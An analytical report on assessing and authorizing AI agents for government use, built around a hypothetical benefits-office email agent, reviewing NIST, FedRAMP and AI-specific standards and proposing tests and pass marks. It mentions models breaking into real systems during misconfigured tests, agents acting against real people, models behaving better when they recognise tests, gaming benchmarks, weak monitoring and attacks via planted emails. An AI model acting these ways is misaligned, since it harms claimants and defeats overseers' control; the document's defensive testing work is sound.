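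NIST is also replacing the taxonomy. The outline refers to the 2025 edition, but NIST released a draft of a new one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), in November 2026. The new draft still organises its subject around attackers, including their goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it will not help with unintended harm. NIST will probably have to update the overlays' references to match the new edition.

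NIST's work on incidents is broader. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition well. At the benefits office, a false entry for a missing proof of rent would fit if the office's rules forbade it and somebody considered one false entry significant. The misread date would not fit, because the agent was doing its assigned job badly.

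NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as from attacks, so it would also cover the misread date.

Both documents mainly help organisations handle incidents, while an authorizing official must decide whether to authorize a system before any incident occurs. The ten key practices are voluntary and primarily for companies that train or test highly capable agents, although organisations that deploy such agents may use them too. Several would still suit an authorization, such as validating the monitors that watch an agent and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work. NIST could also use these kinds of incident, along with its list of attacks, as a starting point for the agent overlay.

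Bank supervisors have extended a different kind of framework. Liu and colleagues complained that US banking guidance on model risk excluded agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including agents. Its 16 components include extensions to model risk management, testing and performance monitoring, as well as cybersecurity and vendor risk (OCC, 2026). The OCC had an easier starting point than NIST because managing model risk has always included checking whether a model's results are right, which security catalogues have no tradition of doing.

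### Identity for agents

NIST is also working on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents. ("Authorization" in the title refers to what an agent may access, not to the security authorization of a system.) NIST asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents, and how organisations might need to adapt current standards to the new risks.

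A separate identity for the benefits agent would not show whether a change it made was right, but another part of the project might help. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project would track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that an organisation can consider their origin when deciding what the agent may do. The case system could then accept an account number that a caseworker typed in and hold one that came from an unverified email. It would also hold requests from honest claimants, so someone would still have to phone them.

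The project's first version does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. If a claimant's own AI assistant writes to the office, the first version will not help staff check whether the assistant really acts for her.

*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that many of the identity problems with agents are decades old. For example, an office that shares one password among five agents has an old problem with a well-known solution. Where access is concerned, this argument supports the defenders of general controls. NIST drew the post's topics from public comments on the proposal, and followed the post in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

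Companies and other groups made similar points when CAISI asked for advice on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The most common recommendation combined least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. Two of the companies that recommended this, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, sell security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent tester's would be. The advice is still sound for actions that an office never wants its agent to take.

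CAISI also launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims for agents to be widely adopted with confidence, to act securely on users' behalf and to work smoothly with other systems. To achieve this, NIST hosts technical meetings, analyses gaps and encourages industry to write the standards. Shared protocols would make it easier for the office to connect its agent to other software, but an assessor would still need testing standards to judge the agent's replies.

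### Standards written for AI

Private buyers do not need to wait for NIST, because other organisations have written standards and lists specifically for AI. Some require a process, while others require a safeguard or a measurement of behaviour.

| Document | What it requires | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | A certification body | Three-year certificate, with yearly surveillance audits |
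| AI Controls Matrix | Safeguards and processes | The provider itself, or an outside auditor for a higher level of assurance | Yearly for self-assessments |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards, and tests of behaviour | An independent auditor and outside testers | Yearly certificate, with tests at least every three months |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Nothing, because it is a list of risks | Nobody | Never |

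ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. It requires an organisation to have AI policies, assign responsibilities, assess the impact of its systems and manage their data. The impact assessments include effects on people, so a company that follows the standard should at least consider what happens to a claimant whose supplement the agent wrongly ends. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the standard covers management processes, not a system's measured behaviour. An auditor can confirm that the agent's seller assessed the danger of wrong decisions without finding out how many the agent makes.

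The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Providers can assess themselves using a questionnaire based on the matrix. The matrix gives buyers a useful list of questions, but a self-assessment is weak evidence about a model because the provider has an interest in a good result. Even an outside auditor would learn about the model's behaviour only where a control requires a test.

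AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires regular tests of what an agent does. Its 2025 text required outside experts to test agents at least every three months, including for harmful outputs, made-up answers and unsafe tool calls. It also has a control on leaks of personal information, the risk that Galdon Clavell and colleagues graded from benchmark results. Quarterly tests are better suited than yearly ones to a product whose model may change several times a year. The benefits office should still ask for the test results and for the number and kind of attacks the testers used, since the certificate alone does not show how thorough the tests were.

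The company behind AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also sells insurance for AI agents. It loses money when an agent it covers causes harm, so it has a reason to want tests that predict harm. It also earns more if buyers believe that SOC 2 is not enough.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its list of agentic risks in December 2025. The list includes tool misuse, poisoned memory and unsafe code execution. Its last entry is "rogue agents", so it covers more than ordinary attacks. A tester could use it to plan an assessment of the benefits agent. There is no examination for compliance with the list, so a provider that claims to "comply" with it has not passed one.

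### What companies disclose about their agents

Companies that sell agents document their certificates far more often than their safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index. The standards include SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, FedRAMP High and ISO/IEC 42001. Because the total combines very different kinds of evidence, it doesn't show how many products have SOC 2 or how many have ISO/IEC 27001. Only one of the five Chinese products documented a standard, compared with 24 of the other 25.

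By contrast, only four products had a system card (a published report of safety tests) that covered the agent as well as the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23.

The gap is widest for business platforms like those the benefits office might use. Across the 13 in the index, two-thirds of the safety entries were empty. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, had SOC 2 and a penetration test by an outside company, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the test's method or results. Salesforce's Agentforce, which is authorized at FedRAMP's High level, was among the platforms that offered optional safeguards but gave little information about built-in ones. Customers usually cannot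 inspect the model, and the provider cannot foresee every use, so each may expect the other to do the testing.

These counts show what companies published, which may be much less than what they did. Staufer and colleagues tested none of the products, and an entry of "none found" can mean that a company tested its agent and kept the results private. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and a provider may show a serious customer more than it publishes. The index covers only information about the agent, so tests of the underlying model alone did not count. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 products.

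The counts are also almost a year old. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the data as a snapshot from December 31, 2025, which predates most of the certifications, models and incidents of 2026. Staufer and colleagues' findings are still good evidence that a buyer could not rely on public documents for an agent's test results, and that a certificate did not mean those results were available.

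### The Eticas mapping

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 AI frameworks with the risk taxonomy of their company, Eticas. For each category of risk, auditors at Eticas judged by hand whether a framework contained a close match, a weaker match or none. Agentic AI, which in their taxonomy includes unintended actions and failures among groups of agents, had the following results:

| Match with agentic AI | Frameworks |
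|---|---|
| Close | AIUC-1, OWASP's agentic list, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, AIR 2024 |
| Weaker | EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| None | The other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001 |

The Agentic Profile is separate from the AI Controls Matrix, which is not among the 18. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that assessing an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 alone will be partial. They attribute the gap to timing, since the binding frameworks took years to negotiate and agents spread within about 18 months. They write that every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later, but their table also lists a close match to AIR 2024, a risk catalogue from 2024.

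The result depends a good deal on how Eticas categorizes the risks. It puts attacks in a separate category, where 11 of the 18 frameworks have a close match, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Eticas places several of OWASP's agentic risks in that category, such as poisoned memory. A framework with no match for agentic AI may therefore still cover some of the ways an attacker could manipulate an agent. The mapping is better evidence of a gap in coverage of the harm an agent causes on its own.

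The 18 frameworks do not include SP 800-53, FedRAMP, SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, so the mapping gives no direct evidence about authorization. A close match also means only that a framework names a risk. OWASP's list, for example, has a close match but does not require anyone to address the risks it names.

Eticas sells audits, so it benefits if readers conclude that the existing frameworks miss something. It has published the main categories of its taxonomy and its summary of the matches, so others can dispute them. But it keeps most of its test designs and all but a few of its severity thresholds private, and a buyer therefore cannot check how Eticas would grade an agent. Eticas says it has turned its taxonomy into tests for five core areas, which do not include agentic AI. It has run the full process, from test to grade, in two of them, privacy and bias.

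## What an assessment of an agent would need to cover

The benefits office could buy an agent with every available certificate and still not know how often the agent gives claimants wrong advice. To find out, the office needs an assessment of that agent doing the office's own job with the mail it receives.

A useful finding starts with a claim that could be false, such as "the agent overlooks fewer than 0.5% of appeals", and a test of that claim. The office has to choose a pass mark before testing, because afterwards it may accept whatever result it got. The finding also needs an expiry date, since a finding about behaviour lapses when the provider replaces the model.

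### Nine criteria

| Subject | Claim | Test | Pass mark | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and environment | The written description matches the agent that runs | Compare it with the live configuration and the logs | No undocumented model, tool or data source | When any of these changes |
| Ordinary behaviour | Serious errors stay below a stated rate | Run the agent on a random sample of real emails | An upper confidence bound below that rate | With a new model or new instructions, or after six months |
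| Resistance to attack | Skilled attackers rarely succeed | Testers who know the design adapt their attacks after each failure | A maximum success rate for each kind of harm | With a new model or safeguard, or after three months |
| Worst reachable outcome | Nothing the model outputs can cause certain harms | Send forbidden tool calls straight to the program that carries them out | The program refuses every one | When tools or permissions change |
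| Unreviewed actions | Risky actions wait for approval, and staff catch the bad ones | Mix false requests in with real ones | A maximum share that staff approve | After six months, or with a new approval screen |
| Monitoring | Staff learn of harmful actions in time | Carry out known harmful actions in a test copy | A minimum share detected and a maximum number of false alarms | With a new model or monitor |
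| Stopping and reversing | Staff can switch the agent off and repair its changes | An unannounced drill | A time limit for each | After a year |
| Retest events | Staff notice when a finding has lapsed | Change the model in the test copy without telling them | They notice before the new model would handle live mail | After a year |
| Assessor | The assessor could have found a serious problem | Include an agent with known faults | The assessor finds the faults and has no stake in the result | With each new assessment |

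The time limits are matters of judgement, although three months for attacks matches the interval at which AIUC-1 requires tests.

Conventional assessors could add about half of this to their work now. They already compare documents with live systems, test access rules and observe recovery drills. These methods cover the task and environment, the worst reachable outcome, stopping the agent and reversing its actions, and most of the events that trigger a retest. Testing the worst reachable outcome applies the containment argument in practice and doesn't require a model.

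An assessor can easily confirm that a change of bank details waits for a caseworker's approval, but that does not show whether the caseworker would notice a fraud. To test this, the assessor can adapt the phishing campaigns that FedRAMP already requires by planting false requests and counting how many the staff approve.

Most security assessors do not have the methods needed to assess an agent's ordinary behaviour, its resistance to adaptive attacks, or its monitoring. For example, someone who knows benefits law has to judge whether a reply about benefits was right, and testers have to keep inventing new attacks.

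Monitoring is easy to overrate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Even a large search of stored logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The search found three cases but left out a set of records that contained a fourth. An office should therefore plant harmful actions and count how many its monitor catches.

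The same reasoning applies to the assessment as a whole. The office can give the assessor an agent deliberately instructed to record missing documents as received. If that agent passes, the tests are too weak to support any finding about the real one.

### Matching scrutiny to the stakes

An agent that books meeting rooms does not need to be assessed against all nine criteria. Liu and colleagues turn their twelve scores into three tiers, which can be used to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs. They suggest measures such as documentation and audit logs for the low tier. For the medium tier, they suggest limits on the model's behaviour, a way to switch the agent off and closer monitoring. For the high tier, they call for outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and sometimes board approval.

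They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, so a single high score decides the tier. This rule is a safe way to choose which agents an outsider should examine, but it distinguishes poorly among the agents it selects. One of their example systems only advises, and a person makes every final decision. It averages 1.42 out of 3 but is still in the top tier because it handles regulated data. The benefits agent would also stay in that tier even if the office cut its permissions so that it could only draft replies. The tier also does not specify what the outsider should measure or how many trials to run.

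Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same agent differently, and their own examples show the problem. They define transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but give them the lowest score for authority to act, which in their rubric is for read-only and advisory agents. A score of 3, for full authority over transactions, would have moved these agents from the middle tier to the top. The scores are only illustrative, but an office that wants lighter scrutiny could make the same choice.

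Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, classify agent platforms by six design features, including security, tools and degree of human control. This classification helps a buyer compare products but is less useful for deciding how thoroughly to test one. The benefits office would do better to set the amount of testing for each claim separately and run the most trials for errors that are both harmful and hard to undo.

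### A plan for the benefits agent

Suppose the office wants the agent to answer most emails without review. It should first take away everything the job does not require. A program outside the model would stop the agent from:

- opening any record except the one whose claim number is in the email
- sending a reply to any address except the one on file
- deleting a record, or starting, changing or ending a benefit
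- recording a document as received when the case has no such file
- leaving notes for later runs

Other actions would wait for a caseworker to review them. The office already expects about 20 changes of bank details a day. Suppose another 40 emails a day bring new contact details and 100 contain facts that affect a benefit, such as the date of a move. Changes of phone number need review because the caseworker who checks a new bank account will ring the number on file, and the former partner could otherwise have changed that number first. The caseworker should also see the original email, not only the agent's summary.

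The mail server would hold each reply for an hour before sending it. With 2,000 emails spread over an eight-hour day, staff could cancel about 250 replies if something went wrong, which would make some of the agent's otherwise irreversible actions reversible.

These restrictions leave six claims that the office has to test by trial.

| Claim | Trials | Pass mark | What happens if the test fails |
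|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.5% of replies contain seriously wrong advice | 2,000 real emails | At most 4 serious errors | The agent answers only simple types of question, after a fresh test on those, and drafts the rest |
| Fewer than 0.5% of appeals go unnoticed | 600 past appeals | None missed | Caseworkers read all mail from anyone with a recent decision |
| Attackers cannot bring about a blocked action | 200 attempts at each of the five | No success | The office refuses to use the agent until the provider has fixed the block |
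| Attackers rarely get a false entry into a record | 200 attempts | At most 4 successes | Caseworkers approve every change, about 667 a day |
| Staff approve fewer than 5% of fraudulent bank changes | 60 planted requests | None approved | The agent no longer handles bank details |
| Staff learn of at least 90% of harmful actions within an hour | 100 planted actions | At most 4 missed | The agent only drafts replies until the monitoring improves |

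The 3/*n* rule for tests with no errors gives the numbers for appeals and bank details. The office can't expect an error-free test for advice, so it needs a version of the rule that allows for errors. The 3 becomes about 4.7 with one error, 6.3 with two, 7.8 with three and 9.2 with four. Four serious errors in 2,000 emails therefore put the upper bound at 0.46%, or about nine bad replies a day. A fifth error would raise it to 0.53%, over the limit.

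The office could get just under the same limit with a test of a little over 600 emails that allows no errors, but many good agents would fail it. An agent that gives seriously wrong advice once in a thousand emails would fail this test about 45% of the time and the longer test about 5% of the time.

The caseworkers who now answer the mail can supply most of the evidence. For 20 working days, they keep answering every email while the agent drafts replies that nobody sends. Each day the office picks 100 emails at random, and another caseworker compares the two replies to each without knowing which the agent wrote. At two minutes a pair, this takes 67 hours in total. The comparison also shows how often the caseworkers give wrong advice, which helps check whether 0.5% is a reasonable limit.

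Appeals need their own test because they are rare. If one email in a hundred is an appeal, the sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20. The office should instead take 600 appeals from its archive, including some whose writers never used the word "appeal". At the 0.5% limit, the agent would overlook one appeal every ten working days. If the official thinks that is too many, the office can send all mail from people with a recent decision straight to a caseworker.

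To test the agent against attacks, the office would hire two outside testers for two weeks and tell them how the agent works. Their results would not give a confidence bound, because real attackers are not a random sample of any population. The office would report that two skilled people with full knowledge of the design had a success rate no higher than 4 in 200. It could then limit the damage by sending a claim to a caseworker after three emails in a day. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker with three independent tries has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once.

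The volume of work limits what a test with planted bank requests can establish. Planting 60 requests at two a day takes 30 working days. Showing that staff approve fewer than 1% of frauds would take 300 requests, or 150 working days. The office could plant ten a day, but then a third of all bank requests would be fake, and caseworkers would become much more suspicious than usual.

After the launch, caseworkers would review 50 random replies a day. If the monitor raises 60 alerts a day, the approvals, reviews and alerts would add up to 270 checks a day. At five minutes each, these checks would take 22.5 hours, which is the work of about three people, while checking every email would take 21 people.

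The official should refuse authorization if a blocked action gets through even once, because the office relied on that block to justify limiting its tests. More than 20 serious errors in the 2,000 emails, a rate above 1%, might also be grounds for refusal. If the provider will not disclose which model answers each email, the official should refuse to let the agent send replies, since the office could not tell when its findings no longer applied.

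When the provider replaces the model, the office can rerun the appeals and the saved emails within a day or two, and have caseworkers read only the replies that differ in substance. But under FedRAMP's current change rules, the new model may already be answering claimants before the retest is finished. This works only if the provider keeps the old model available during the retest, or if the office has enough staff to go back to checking drafts.

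### Who should run which tests

| | Tests | What it should give the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How each model responds to adaptive attacks, and whether it cheats on tasks it cannot finish honestly | Results for every model that may answer, and warning before a replacement |
| Service provider | The complete product, including its filters, blocks and monitoring | A test copy, the name of the model behind each reply, and time to test a new one |
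| Benefits office | Its own instructions, mail, permissions and approvers | Reports of failures |

The developer knows the model best and can spread the cost of expensive attack tests over all its customers. But its results do not carry over directly to the office. The office can use them to rule out weak models and then test its own set-up.

A provider can test its blocks and its monitor once for all customers. FedRAMP could have an independent assessor check that work and let agencies reuse the results, as agencies already do for encryption. The office using the agent has to check the agent's replies itself, since the office knows the right answers.

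A written plan would also help the office request missing evidence under FedRAMP's "demonstrable need" rule. The office could cite the specific claim it has to support and the test it cannot run itself, which is a stronger case than a general concern about AI.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have already assessed a developer's claims about its models' behavior, though for a different kind of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The section divides its argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

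In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and after its comments the reviewers made only wording changes, clarifications and similar edits.

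They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

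The reasoning and doubts behind the verdict are more useful to an official than the verdict itself. A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited abilities no longer holds for a more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. There is also doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk, and testing them on a deliberately bad agent helps to expose that problem. The review is weak evidence about casework, because it concerned catastrophic harm and the reviewers worked from the company's own account of its tests.

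METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Readers could therefore check less of what METR relied on than in October. An authorizing official should ask to see such evidence in confidence, or at least ask the assessor to describe what is missing, as METR did.

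People disagree about whether METR is independent enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

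An assessor's lack of authority matters less in a security authorization, because the official can refuse the product whatever its maker thinks of the assessor. Social ties matter there too, but FedRAMP's assessors have a more direct conflict of interest because the companies they assess pay them. The benefits office can depend less on any assessor by choosing the test emails itself and keeping them secret.

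Assessors must also know how to test an agent without causing harm. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that agents in one of AISI's own tests took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. The benefits office should test attacks on a copy of the case system with invented claimants, and make sure no email can leave that copy.

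The assessor's own security also matters, because the assessor would hold claimants' emails and a collection of working attacks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers in March stole one of the keys it uses to access public models, and in May probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Objections to testing behaviour

The comparisons take 67 hours and the outside testers take 160. Writing the test requests and running the drills might bring the plan's total to 300 hours. The benefits office would save about 144 hours of work a day compared with checking every email, so it would recover that time in a little over two days. But an office with 50 emails a day would need 40 working days just to receive 2,000 emails, and 300 hours is more than it spends on its mail in three months. Small offices therefore need shared tests from the provider, or an agent that only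 writes drafts.

Tests also age quickly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the results to distinguish between them. This is a good argument against relying on one permanent benchmark, but a weaker one against testing an agent on its own work, because the office receives 2,000 new emails every day that can be used to test it. The attack tests age faster, so they should expire sooner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four AI developers, gives the dates it covers, February 16 to March 16, so a reader can see that it does not cover a model released in April.

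A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own argument and notes that such awareness may be more common than it believes. The benefits office can avoid much of the problem by having the agent draft replies to real emails as they arrive, since the model's input is then the same as after launch. Planted attacks are harder to disguise. Caseworkers' daily review of 50 replies provides a further check. If the agent made two serious errors in 2,000 test emails and then makes ten in its first 1,000 reviewed replies, the office should go back to drafts while it finds out why. Sampling will still miss a model that misbehaves only in very rare situations.

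The last objection is that providers will tune their agents to meet any pass mark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her criticism applies less to a claimant's question about a housing supplement, because a caseworker can look up the right answer. Tuning an agent to answer such questions correctly helps the office, as long as the agent also does well on emails the provider has never seen.

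The office should therefore tell the provider what kinds of errors the agent made, but keep the test emails secret and draw new ones for each retest. It also has to limit the number of retests. With a 95% confidence bound, an agent whose real error rate is exactly at the limit can pass up to one time in twenty. If the provider submits ten slightly different versions with that error rate, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%.
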